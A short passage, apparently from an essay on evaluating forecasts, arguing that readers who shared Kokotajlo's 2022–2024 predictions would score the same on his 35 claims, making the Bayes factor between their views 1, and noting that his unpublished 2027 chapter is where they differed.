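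Those readers agreed with Kokotajlo about 2022 to 2024, so they would have earned the same grade as he did on all 35 claims. The Bayes factor between his view and theirs is therefore 1, whatever the grade. They disagreed with him about 2027, but he never published the chapter on that year.
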